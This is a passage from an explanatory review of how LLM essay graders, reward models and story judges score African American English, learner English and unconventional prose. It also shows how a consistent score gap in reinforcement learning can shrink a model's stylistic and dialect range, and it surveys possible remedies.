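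Yang also compared how training on each text would change a model's parameters. The two versions of one problem produced less similar changes (0.35) than two unrelated SAE texts did (0.57). Deleting 15% of the characters from an SAE text had about the same effect (0.36). Yang concludes that AAE is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text, but the result shows only that models would learn something different from it. That difference matters for graders too, because what a grader learns from SAE essays may not carry over to AAE essays.

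None of this shows that hard-to-predict text gets lower scores. Yang had ten reward models each score the same correct answer twice, once after the problem in SAE and once after the problem in AAE. This tests whether an answer gets a lower score because the problem was written in AAE, not how reward models grade AAE prose.

Five of the ten models scored the answer significantly higher after the SAE question, three scored it higher after the AAE question, and two showed no significant difference. The direction also changed with the task:

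| Type of problem | Average gap (positive favors the SAE question) |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Math | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

All of these gaps are small, with effect sizes (d) of at most 0.25. The AAE version was harder to predict for about 96% of the problems, so if reward models marked down anything that followed hard-to-predict text, every task should have leaned towards SAE. Some tasks did not, which is mild evidence against predictability as a cause. It is only mild because the hard-to-predict text was in the question, and the models were scoring the answer.

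Better evidence comes from Yang's figures for the 2,019 tweets that make up most of the human-made pairs in the study by Mire and colleagues. The AAE tweets were harder to predict than their standard translations by about 1.06 nats per token, roughly twice the gap for the reasoning problems. A grader that rewarded predictability should have strongly preferred the translations. The conventional reward models shared no preference on the human-made pairs, so they were not responding mainly to predictability.

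Researchers could test this further with data they already have. In about 8% of the tweet pairs, the AAE version was easier to predict. If predictability matters, AAE should do better in those pairs than in the rest.

Yang's results also suggest that predictability is a poor guide to how well models handle a text. Randomly deleting 15% of the characters made the reasoning problems harder to predict than translating them into AAE did. But the AAE translation lowered the models' accuracy by about 3.1 percentage points, while none of the other changes, including the deletions, lowered it by more than 1.2. Something about AAE besides its unpredictability evidently reduced their accuracy, though the models were solving problems rather than grading essays.

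### Judges and predictable stories

Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant also makes it score predictable fiction higher when it acts as a judge. This training tends to make the model's own writing more uniform. If it also teaches the model to reward uniform writing, a writing model that learned to be more original would score no better, and might score worse.

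Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from their base models through each stage of training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories for ten prompts (1,389 in all) and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

The models' stories became more predictable after training. Measured with a base model from the other family, surprise per token fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr. But when the prompt asked which story was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, the data can't rule out growth of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability.

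This result measures how much the preference grew, so it doesn't rule out a strong preference from the start. The OLMo-2 judges did lean towards predictable stories at every stage, though only the base model's lean was statistically significant. Zephyr's judges leaned slightly the other way. The steepest lean was 6.9 percentage points per nat. At that rate, the 1.06-nat gap between the AAE tweets and their translations would lead an otherwise evenly split judge to pick the standard version about 57% of the time. The best estimate is therefore a small effect, but the extrapolation is rough because the stories didn't vary in dialect and the slope is uncertain (the steepest value in its confidence interval would give 69%).

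Some of the less predictable stories in the study were also flawed. To test judges fairly, Nik Khah and Bahreini wanted pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, and they tried three ways of getting them from Zephyr. Asking for an improbable story didn't work, perhaps because the model turned to melodrama, which is quite predictable. Raising the temperature made stories less predictable but damaged some of them. In one, a map shows a river, and the next line says that the river hasn't existed for centuries. Third, they picked the most and least predictable of the model's ordinary stories, but some of the least predictable ones also contradicted themselves.

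The two researchers read eight pairs of stories without knowing which story in each pair was more predictable. They gave three of the less predictable stories 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, compared with one of the more predictable stories, and they judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. A grader that made the same choices would be as accurate as the researchers. Eight pairs and two readers are too few for firm conclusions, particularly as the researchers chose four of the pairs because they were extreme.

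The warning applies to Tutone and colleagues' finding that Llama 3.3 gave lower scores to stories that were harder for it to predict, because some of those stories may have been worse. It applies less to good experimental prose, where the surprises are deliberate. A fair test would need unpredictable stories by skilled writers. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest human-written stories with human ratings as one way to get them.

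### Why predictability fits second-language English badly

Learner errors, such as missing articles, are unexpected, so they should raise cross-entropy. Correct but plain English should lower it, because a writer with a narrower vocabulary uses more of the words that a model rates as probable. In the peer-review experiment, the non-native-like papers had less varied vocabulary than the native-like ones (58.0 against 63.9 on a standard measure). Macharla Vasu and colleagues didn't measure how predictable the papers were, but the plainer versions were probably easier to predict.

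A grader that rewarded predictability would favor plain learner English over polished native prose, but none of the six reviewers significantly favored it. If another grader does mark down correct, plain English, unpredictability is unlikely to be the reason.

The essay deductions that Jadhav and colleagues found don't fit this explanation well either. Llama took off about three times as much for slang and contractions as for misspellings, missing articles and run-on sentences. Yet contractions are among the most predictable words in English, while misspellings are nearly always surprising. Nobody has published cross-entropy figures for those essays, but the informal versions are unlikely to be three times as surprising as the ones with errors.

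### What graders learn from human raters

Reward models learn from people's choices between texts, and many essay graders learn from human raters' scores. If those people marked AAE down, a model that accurately copied their judgment would mark it down too. If this explanation is right, a grader's score gaps should resemble those of the people it learned from.

Johnson and VanBrackle (2012), in *Linguistic Discrimination in Writing Assessment*, tested how human raters treat such writing by adding altered essays to a real exam, a one-hour writing test that students at Georgia's public universities had to pass to continue into their second year. The essays were identical except for their errors, which were typical of AAE, of second-language English or of writers of standard English. Johnson and VanBrackle call all three "errors" but acknowledge that linguists would call the AAE forms features.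 The raters gave 358 scores without knowing they were in a study. They were harsher on AAE features and more lenient towards second-language errors.

Since the exam tested command of standard English, some deduction for AAE was proper, but it was unfair to penalize AAE speakers more than second-language learners. Both groups leave out "is", for example, and the omission departs equally from standard English. Johnson and VanBrackle had heard raters call dialect features "lazy" or "careless" while excusing learners because they were still learning. If the raters in the experiment thought the same way, their scores partly reflected their assumptions about the writer.

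Johnson and VanBrackle cite two earlier studies in which raters reacted more harshly to second-language learners' errors and two in which raters were often harsher on native speakers, who "should know better". A model trained on human scores could therefore be harsher on either group, depending on who did the scoring.

The evidence on peer reviewers is weaker. Politzer-Ahles, Girolamo and Ghali (2020), in *Preliminary evidence of linguistic bias in academic reviewing*, asked scholars to rate the scientific quality of four short abstracts. Each had a version in standard academic English and another with changes such as "development of the tone in bilingual child", which readers could still understand. The results suggested that scholars rated the non-standard versions lower, but the evidence was statistically inconclusive. Only 37 people rated all four abstracts, and another 16 rated some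 of them. The researchers also deliberately made the non-standard English worse than that of most non-native scholars they knew.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also cite a study of submissions to the medical journal *Stroke*. Papers from non-English-speaking countries received lower priority scores and were less likely to be accepted, even after adjustment for other factors. The study examined real decisions, but we can't use it to separate the effect of language from every other difference between countries.

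*Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* cites earlier work suggesting that US science teachers may expect less of English learners and therefore give them lower scores. A model that reproduced those scores perfectly would have no error by the usual measure, but it would also reproduce any unfairness in them.

So human raters can supply biased labels, but it's less clear whether those labels cause the gaps in model graders, because the raters' patterns don't match the models' very well. The Georgia raters were lenient towards second-language errors, but Llama and Qwen took about a point off essays with non-native phrasing. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on human scores of TOEFL essays still raised German speakers' scores above the human ones by more than it raised other groups' scores, so it can't have learned that gap from its labels alone.

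One possible reason for the mismatch is that a model learns the raters' standards but not the allowances they make. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) notes that human raters adjust their expectations to background information that comes with an essay. Without that information, a model may judge the essay against an idealized native speaker's writing. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it.

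### Too little AAE to learn from

Raters can only give AAE biased labels if they see it, and most probably saw very little. Mire and colleagues used their dialect classifier to estimate how AAE-like the training data was for 13 of their 17 reward models, the ones whose data was public. The average scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.39 for AAE tweets and similar texts. The classifier tends to give formal writing a low score in any dialect, and a small number of AAE texts would barely change an average. Even so, these datasets probably contain little AAE.

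Biased labels and a scarcity of AAE in the training data would affect scores differently. If thousands of raters had consistently marked AAE down, we would expect reward models to share a preference for SAE. If the training data had contained hardly any AAE, the models' scores for it would depend on what they had learned from other text, and some models could prefer AAE while others preferred SAE.

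Scarcity seems to explain the results on human-made pairs better, because the conventional reward models split evenly between the two dialects. It also seems to explain Yang's reward-model results better. Two of those models, from the research institute Ai2, were built on versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. The one built on the base version favored SAE questions by 0.41 points, and the one built on the assistant version favored AAE questions by 0.19. A preference that reverses with the starting model probably doesn't accurately reflect what human raters thought.

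Scarcity can also explain why rule-made AAE did so badly. The programs' respellings, such as "deh" for "the", are rare in preference data, but misspellings and garbled text are probably more common there, mostly in the losing reply. A reward model that had learned to mark down garbled text could also mark down "deh owner of deh device". This is a guess, but checking how often misspelled replies lose in the training data would be an easy test.

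Human labels could also teach a reward model to prefer predictable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini cite research showing that people who compare model outputs tend to favor familiar text. A reward model could learn this preference from comparisons of standard prose alone, then apply it to a dialect that none of the raters had read.

### What the rubric asks for

The wording of a prompted judge's instructions can also lead it to score form when the score is meant for content. "Clarity" can mean that a reader can follow the argument, or that the sentences look like edited prose. "Fluency" usually means that the language is grammatical and sounds natural, but rubric writers seldom specify whom it should sound natural to. "Polish" comes close to meaning standard edited English.

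The tweets are good evidence that the wording of a question affects the scores. Conventional reward models, which scored the human-made pairs without being asked a question, showed no shared preference for either dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* had three general-purpose models rate the 2,019 tweet pairs from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. When they rated one tweet at a time, all three rated the standard versions as more articulate, with d between 0.59 and 0.69. The gap was smaller for determination, with d below 0.2.

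These are traits people attribute to a speaker, not scores for prose. But articulation and incoherence come closest to a writing rubric, and they and lack of sophistication had the largest gaps. The texts were the same for every trait, so their unpredictability alone can't explain why the gap was large for one trait and almost absent for another. A judge scoring "clarity" might behave much as these models did when rating articulation.

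The same effect appeared with a grading prompt in the peer-review experiment, where four of the six reviewers preferred native-like papers once the prompt told them to put weight on style. However, Macharla Vasu and colleagues report that changing the ordinary reviewing prompt did not alter the direction or significance of any effect. A rubric may create a gap only if it gives style real weight, so a passing mention of "clear writing" may do little harm.

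Changing a single word in the prompt can reverse some judges' choices. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested their judges by having them choose between a story and the same words in random order. One Zephyr judge picked the story 88% of the time when asked which text was better, but picked the scrambled words 87% of the time when asked which was more *creative*. It apparently treated "creative" as meaning "unusual". The other trained judges also failed the test, mostly because they tended to pick whichever text came first.

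These are small models by current standards, and a stronger judge would probably pass. But the result suggests that graders don't always penalize unconventional prose. A rubric that stresses correctness could lead a judge to mark down deliberate fragments, while one that stresses creativity could lead a weak judge to reward broken sentences. In both cases, the judge would be ignoring what the fragments do in the story.

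Scoring each criterion separately shows where the problem is but doesn't remove it. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that a strong open model, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed fairly well with human raters on overall essay scores, at about 0.6 on an index where 1 is perfect. When scoring individual traits, the models were consistently stricter than people about grammar and conventions. Essays in AAE or learner English would probably lose more points to this strictness than essays in standard English, because the grader would find more in them to mark down. The study didn't compare these groups.

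Rubric wording can't be the whole explanation. Jadhav and colleagues told their judges to ignore grammar, informality and non-standard English, and the judges still took points off. A judge may count good language toward an essay's quality even when instructed not to. Reward models have no written rubric, so their gaps must come from their training.

### Comparing texts side by side

The side-by-side study had models rate the two versions of each tweet both separately and together. The models rated each version five times, and the study used the most common score. If format matters, the gap between the two versions' scores should be larger when the models see both together.

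The gaps mostly grew when the three main models were given the tweets together. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes increased by about 52% on average, and the gaps widened for almost all traits with Llama 3.1 8B and for most traits with GPT-4o mini. The increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama, so side-by-side comparison does not always widen the gaps.

The models could have given both tweets a 4 for intelligence, so a need to break ties can't explain the increase. Even when Llama 3.1 8B rated the tweets separately and gave them similar scores for intelligence or articulation, it tended to put more probability on scores of 1 and 2 for the AAE tweet. A whole-number score can hide a slight preference like this, and a direct comparison may reveal it, which could explain the increase.

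Dialect was the main difference between the two tweets, which may also have affected the ratings. A model rating two nearly identical texts may treat the difference between them as the thing to rate. Essays by two students also differ in argument, evidence and length, so dialect might stand out less, and the increase in the experiment could overstate what happens when a judge compares them. The increase is more relevant to a judge choosing between two drafts with much the same content.

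The study also labeled the tweets for the models as AAE or SAE. The labels widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini in side-by-side ratings, but had no consistent effect when the models rated tweets one at a time. A label doesn't change the tweet's wording and, if anything, should make the dialect less surprising, so the wider gaps are easier to explain if the models associate AAE itself with negative traits. They could have learned this association from what people write about the dialect and its speakers.

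It is unclear whether the same increase would appear in scores for prose. The study's questions were about traits such as laziness and rudeness, which a judge with a good rubric has no reason to consider. Side-by-side comparison also can't explain the gaps in experiments where graders scored each text on its own, including those with the rule-made AAE pairs and the essays with non-native phrasing.

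## What happens when the score becomes a training reward

A half-point deduction on one essay does limited harm. In training, the same deduction applies to thousands of drafts, and each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have changed. Developers do train writing models this way. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), from Alibaba, describes training a storytelling model on the judgments of a purpose-built reward model.

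### How a gap changes what a model writes

Training on a score is a form of reinforcement learning. If the score were all that mattered, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually keep a copy of the model from before this training, called the *reference model*, and penalize drift away from it. The training program tries to maximize

average reward − β × drift

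The usual measure of drift from the reference model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the texts the new model writes, where π(y) is the new model's probability of writing text y and π₀(y) is the reference model's. The developer chooses β, the weight on the KL penalty. A larger β keeps the new model closer to the reference model and reduces the reward's influence.

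Suppose that training has found the best compromise. Moving a little probability from one text to another can no longer raise the total, so r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every text. Rearranging this gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The new probability is the old one multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a full proof of this standard result.

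Now take two equally good versions of a text, one standard and one variant, with a score gap of δ. Dividing the variant's formula by the standard version's gives

new odds of the variant = old odds × exp(−δ/β)

If the model used to write the variant 20% of the time and the standard version 80% of the time, the old odds were 0.25. With a gap of 0.5, the results are:

| β | Odds multiplied by | New odds | New share of the variant |
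|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 0.17% |

The grader scores the variant half a point lower in every row. Whether the variant becomes somewhat less common or almost disappears depends on β, which has nothing to do with dialect or style.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to explain why models lose variety in training. Steady differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, and a β as low as 0.001 in effect leaves only one solution. On this account, the training objective itself causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that the KL penalty only counteracts the pull toward one kind of output, so developers have to tune it carefully.

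If a fair grader gives the two versions the same reward, their relative probabilities under the formula don't change, however small β is. Fair scores therefore preserve the reference model's range without widening it, so a variant that started with a 1% share would stay at 1%.

### Why an effect size cannot stand in for the gap

Most published results on AAE are effect sizes, which can't be used as δ because δ has to be measured in reward points. For example, the reward models that Mire and colleagues tested had an average d of 0.68 on rule-made AAE.

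Two reward models can both have a d of 0.68 but different average gaps. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the first model and 2 points in the second, the average gaps are 0.068 and 1.36 points. With β at 0.25, training on the first would reduce a variant's share from 20% to 16%, while training on the second would reduce it to about 0.1%.

The gap and β must also be on the same scale. Multiplying every reward by ten without changing β has the same effect as cutting β to a tenth. To predict how training with a reward model would affect AAE, we need the model's average gap in raw points and the β used in that training run.

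Even the average gap can mislead, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. If every prompt has a gap of 0.5, a β of 0.25 reduces the variant's share from 20% to 3.3%. If half the prompts have a gap of 1 and the rest have none, the average gap is still 0.5, but the variant's overall share falls only to about 10%, because it stays at 20% on the prompts with no gap and nearly vanishes on the others.

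### Scores compared within a group

Many developers compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. The original version of the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), also divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, give the formula as

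advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The further an answer's advantage is from zero, the more training raises or lowers its probability.

Suppose a model writes eight equally good answers. Six are in standard English and score 8, and two are in a variant and score 7.5. The average is 7.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.217, so each standard answer gets an advantage of +0.58 and each variant answer gets −1.73.

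If the gap is a tenth as large, so that the variants score 7.95, the average becomes 7.9875 and the standard deviation about 0.0217, but the advantages are still +0.58 and −1.73. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap, so a grader that scores the standard version slightly higher has the same effect on this group as one that scores it much higher.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, describes a similar case. If seven of eight answers get the same score and the eighth scores higher by the smallest possible amount, the eighth receives the same advantage as a single right answer among seven wrong ones.

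Rarity makes the push against each variant stronger. If only one of the eight answers is in the variant, its advantage is −2.65.

Real groups usually contain better and worse answers, which dilutes the effect. Suppose that the six standard answers score 9, 8.5, 8, 8, 7.5 and 7, and that a fair grader would give the two variants 9 and 7. Both kinds then have the same average quality, and a grader with a gap takes the same amount off each variant:

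| Group | Gap | Average advantage, standard | Average advantage, variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good answers | 0.5 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Equally good answers | 0.05 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Answers of varying quality | 0.5 | +0.16 | −0.48 |
| Answers of varying quality | 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.05 |

When quality varies, the size of the gap matters again, and a gap of 0.05 has almost no effect. Even with a gap of 0.5, the better of the two variants gets +0.80, so training still makes it more likely, though a fair grader would have given it +1.33. The danger is therefore greatest when a model's answers to a prompt are all about equally good, because dialect or style may then be the main reason their scores differ.

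Li, Zhang and colleagues analyze the same problem for random errors in a reward model's scores. If the errors are large relative to real differences in quality, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies them. Random errors partly cancel out over many prompts because they favor different answers at different times, but a consistent dialect gap would not cancel out.

Some developers now leave the division out. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a version of GRPO without it, which makes updates noisier. In experiments by Li, Zhang and colleagues, dropping the division raised a model's win rate on creative writing prompts from 61.1% to 68.1%. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, compared with 5.28 before this training.

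### What can weaken or reverse the effect

The grader can reward or penalize the variant only when the model writes it. When 20% of answers use the variant, about 83% of groups of eight answers include at least one that does. At 3.3%, only about 24% of groups do. A group without the variant does not directly push the model away from it, so the decline slows as the variant becomes rare. Rarity can also prevent recovery, because even a grader that gave AAE narration high scores could not teach it to a model that never wrote any.

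The formula also describes where training would end if it ran long enough, but real training usually stops earlier, so the percentages in the first table are closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

The gap can reverse when a prompt calls for dialect. If a user requests a story with a narrator who speaks AAE, a version in standard English doesn't follow the instructions, and a grader that checks for this should score it lower. With β at 0.25 and a gap of half a point in the variant's favor, the variant's share would rise from 20% to 65%. A developer whose training prompts include many such requests could increase the model's use of dialect.

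In principle, then, a model could learn to write standard English by default and AAE on request. But the same parameters produce both, so training on prompts that don't mention dialect could also affect stories where a user asks for one. Users also don't always name the style they want. Someone might ask for a story about a woman who won't answer the phone and hope to be surprised by sentence fragments.

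### When the grader rewards ornate prose

A grader's preference for ornate prose, like the one Heilig found in OpenAI's models, can narrow a model's range, just as a preference for standard prose can. If a model writes plainly 90% of the time and ornately 10% of the time, and the grader gives ornate prose one extra point, training with a β of 0.25 would raise the ornate share to 86%.

The prose would become less conventional but also less varied. Spare narrators would become rare for the same reason that AAE narrators might. Plain-spoken AAE narrators would also become rare, even if the grader did not penalize AAE. A test that only checked whether a trained model still broke the rules of edited English could miss this loss.

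### Reward models for stories

The reward in these examples is meant to represent quality, but how well it does so for fiction is doubtful. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, treating the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from having had longer to collect votes.

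On 2,480 newer pairs of stories, the study's best reward models picked the more popular story 78% of the time. The best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 73%. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first scored 72%, lower than those that didn't.

The team also read 50 pairs to see why stories lost. Many losing stories felt dry, and some were hard to finish because of confusing plots or "strange diction". A few had grammatical errors, but these were not typical. This is mildly reassuring for writers who break grammatical rules, but less so for those who use unusual words.

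A separate analysis looked for features that predicted which story won. The strongest predictor, first-person narration that stays on the narrator's own perspective, counted against a story. Dialect narrators often speak in the first person, so a reward model that learned this pattern could push a writing model away from them without responding to dialect itself. However, the simple model behind the analysis predicted only 61.2% of the winners, and detailed accounts of a protagonist's thoughts and feelings counted in a story's favor.

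Reward models readily learn such incidental patterns. Winning stories in the unbalanced data were usually longer, and a reward model trained without a correction for length strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs.

The 78% figure also comes from human-written stories, while a model in training is graded on stories it wrote itself. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then took the stories a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The 46 people who compared them chose the higher-scored story 56.4% of the time. The reward model was also tested on five other writing benchmarks, which consist largely of edited machine-written text. Its accuracy was between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth, compared with 50% for guessing.

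Picking the highest-scoring of 64 stories is a mild form of optimization, and readers only slightly preferred the result. Reinforcement learning can optimize the same score much more strongly. Fein and colleagues suggest that their reward models could improve writing models, but they didn't train a writing model.

### What training does to stylistic range

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, did train one, and measured how its style changed. They started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B already trained on human stories from the same Reddit forum. The model wrote stories for 25,000 prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared each story with a human one for the same prompt. The model received a reward when Gemini preferred its story. They told Gemini to consider fit to the prompt, coherence, imagery, tension and narrative substance.

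Afterward, a stronger judge, GPT-5.5, compared 200 new stories with human ones under different instructions. The reward-trained model won slightly more than 22% of the time, up from about 2% for the original Llama model. GPT-5.5 also labeled each story on 15 features, including genre, tone, pacing and amount of dialogue. By these labels, the reward-trained model had the narrowest range of any model in the experiment and was the least like human writers.

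More than half of the model's stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other models, including the one it started from. In one story, massive stone gates sag before the "utter, unmollified novelty" of the first human to arrive.

The judge's criteria may explain part of this, since ominous stories have tension and overwritten ones have plenty of imagery. If so, the model learned to meet the criteria in the prompt and applied them everywhere. Damani and colleagues didn't vary the criteria, so this is an inference.

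The change took one pass through the prompts, about 195 updates of 128 prompts each. It also happened without the division by the standard deviation, so that step can't have caused it. But β was only 0.001. At that setting, a tone with a 10% share could rise to about 50% by winning just 0.22 percentage points more often, if training continued until it converged.

Damani and colleagues tried setting the penalty's weight, β, to 0, 0.001 and 0.01. The highest value kept the stories only somewhat closer to human ones and limited the gain in reward. They argue that the penalty works word by word, while tone and overwriting are properties of a whole story.

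Another of their models was rewarded partly for writing stories that a separate model couldn't distinguish from human ones. It won almost as often as the first model and its stories were much more varied, so raising the score doesn't have to reduce variety so much.

These are good measurements of a large change in style, but they come from one small model and one training judge. GPT-5.5, rather than human readers, assigned the style labels, and a label such as "overwritten" involves taste. Damani and colleagues also didn't test whether a stronger writing model would lose as much range.

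Li, Zhang and colleagues measured variety in a different way. They trained two Llama models on 10,000 ordinary chatbot prompts, with a reward model supplying the scores, then counted how many answers to the same prompt differed in meaning:

| Model | Distinct answers before | Distinct answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.28 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.95 | 2.31 |

Training hardly changed the variety of wording. The share of distinct four-word sequences fell from 93.9% to 92.8% for the smaller model and rose from 91.7% to 94.6% for the larger one. The loss was mainly in the range of ideas rather than in style.

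When Li, Zhang and colleagues also rewarded answers for differing in meaning, the smaller model's count rose to 5.49 and its win rates improved. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, rewarded variety in genre, tone, style and names, and their diversity scores averaged more than 9% higher than those of other methods. Both results suggest much of the narrowing comes from what developers choose to reward.

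Sameness also has causes other than reward training. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people judged which of two stories was closer to a third. Models' stories were consistently more alike than people's, across model families, sizes and kinds of later training. A model that writes similar stories after reward training may have written fairly similar ones before it.

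### Whether anyone has measured a loss of dialect

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how often a model writes AAE, second-language English or a dialect narrator before and after training on a model grader's scores. The studies of variety would probably have missed such a loss:

- None of the 15 features that Damani and colleagues used concerns dialect. Their labels for writing style do include "minimalist" and "experimental", but the changes they highlight are in tone and description.
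- The classifier that Li, Zhang and colleagues used groups answers with the same meaning. An answer in AAE and the same answer in SAE should therefore count as one, and losing either would leave the total unchanged.
- Solati Dehkordi and Lampos sort style into descriptive, action-focused and dialogue-heavy writing. A model could score perfectly for variety with every story in SAE.

The closest study, *Aligning to What?* (2025), trained models on human preference data and tested them for covert bias, such as the traits and jobs they associate with AAE speakers. Most of Mistral 7B's associations didn't change significantly, while Llama 3's seemed slightly easier to shift. The study also trained two models on data that included replies translated into AAE. A model's associations with a dialect may affect how it writes, but the study didn't measure how often the models used AAE.

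*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six instruction-tuned models. Given the start of a text in AAE, all six favoured an SAE continuation, and negative concord ("ain't nobody") was among the strongest triggers. Without a test of the same models before instruction tuning, we can't tell when the preference arose. It could have come from the pretraining text, since even base models predict AAE less well than SAE.

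The claim that training reduces dialect use is therefore an inference, and for AAE it is weaker than the formula might suggest. A consistent gap in scores would reduce the dialect's share of a model's output, and Damani and colleagues showed that style can change within about 200 updates. But reward models agreed in preferring SAE only when programs had written the AAE. Training on a reward model that favors human-written AAE might even increase a model's use of the dialect.

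For second-language English, the peer-review experiment suggests that training on those reviewers' scores should leave the balance between native-like and plainer prose roughly unchanged. But because the reviewers preferred confident papers, a model would probably learn to write "shows" where a careful author would write "suggests", whatever the author's first language.

### Who would be affected

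Writers who use a model to draft or continue their own text could be harmed the most. An AAE speaker who asks for the next paragraph of a personal essay might get one in SAE, and would then have to rewrite it or accept a change of voice halfway through. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites earlier research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses AAE.

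Novelists face a similar problem with dialect narrators and sentence fragments, although they are more likely to ask for these explicitly. Second-language writers may want a model to correct their errors, but not to replace their plain sentences with idioms they would never use or their cautious claims with confident ones. Readers also lose variety if stories from many writers start to share the same ominous tone.

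### Whether people want replies in their dialect

If AAE speakers don't want a chatbot to answer in AAE, a reward that discourages such answers may serve them well. The best evidence that they don't comes from *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 written conversations between a person and someone in a role such as a doctor or teacher. They had three language models rewrite the lines of the doctor, teacher or similar figure in AAE at low, medium and high strength, and presented that speaker as a chatbot. Twelve university students who regularly used AAE then rated the conversations.

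The SAE version scored best on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAE increased. The students were also less inclined to talk to the AAE versions.

The result was different for speech, where eight AAE speakers preferred an African American voice to a standard American one. They rated the African American voice highest when it used SAE wording. With a little AAE added, it still beat the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to engage, but a lot of AAE again lowered most ratings. The raters therefore accepted some signs of a shared background.

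The raters may have been rejecting bad AAE, and better AAE might have scored higher. The versions with the strongest dialect averaged more than three pronunciation respellings per turn, which Finch and colleagues suggest made the dialect seem exaggerated and offensive. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but raters commented that most versions sounded like a young man. Finch and colleagues also suggest that people may prefer SAE because they are used to technology that uses it, in which case their preferences could change.

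The experiment didn't test a chatbot that answers users in their own dialect, either. The researchers rewrote only the chatbot's side of each conversation, and in the spoken versions the user had a standard American voice. The students were therefore watching a chatbot use AAE with someone who wasn't using it. Many AAE speakers would not do that with a stranger at work.

A dozen students at one university can't represent all AAE speakers, but their ratings are a good reason not to make AAE a chatbot's default. The ratings are also compatible with the finding that Black users want to choose when a model uses AAE. But the students were rating replies from a doctor or a shop assistant. A reader who would distrust a doctor's chatbot that wrote "deh" for "the" might still want a novel's narrator to say "She been knew my mama was sick", and a reward that makes both less likely does not distinguish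 between the two uses.

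## Ways to reduce the penalty, and what each gives up

A grader that ignored style would stop marking down dialect, but it also couldn't judge a narrator's voice or tell whether a story follows a request for AAE. Several remedies involve this trade-off. Others need group labels, skilled raters or an author's complete works. Researchers have tested few of them on AAE or unconventional prose, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

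### Instructions and separate scores

The easiest remedy is to tell a prompted judge to ignore style, but this didn't stop the essay deductions that Jadhav and colleagues found. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* tested an instruction to rate AAE and SAE tweets fairly. It narrowed the gaps in more than half of cases, but the results varied with the wording and from one run to the next. Such an instruction is worth including, but developers have to test the exact wording they plan to use.

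Another option is to score content and conventions separately. *MAGIC* (2025) describes an essay-grading system in which one grader scores only grammar and mechanics, from 0 to 6, using its own rubric. A teacher can then see how many points a student lost on conventions and decide how much conventions should count.

This works only if the scores are separate. Raters often let one overall impression influence every score, which is known as a *halo*. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 models on 2,377 essays in Portuguese and English. Asking for each criterion in a separate call, instead of all at once, halved the halo, but grading an essay on five criteria then takes five calls. The study didn't compare dialects, so we don't know whether separate calls would also shrink a dialect gap.

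The criteria also need careful wording. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) has models score second-language essays on one aspect at a time, with instructions that separate how understandable the language is from how understandable the content is. A criterion like "clarity" combines the two. But in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, a few keywords per trait generally worked better than long guidelines. Models also agreed with human raters more closely on a single overall score than on separate traits, so scoring traits separately may reduce accuracy somewhat.

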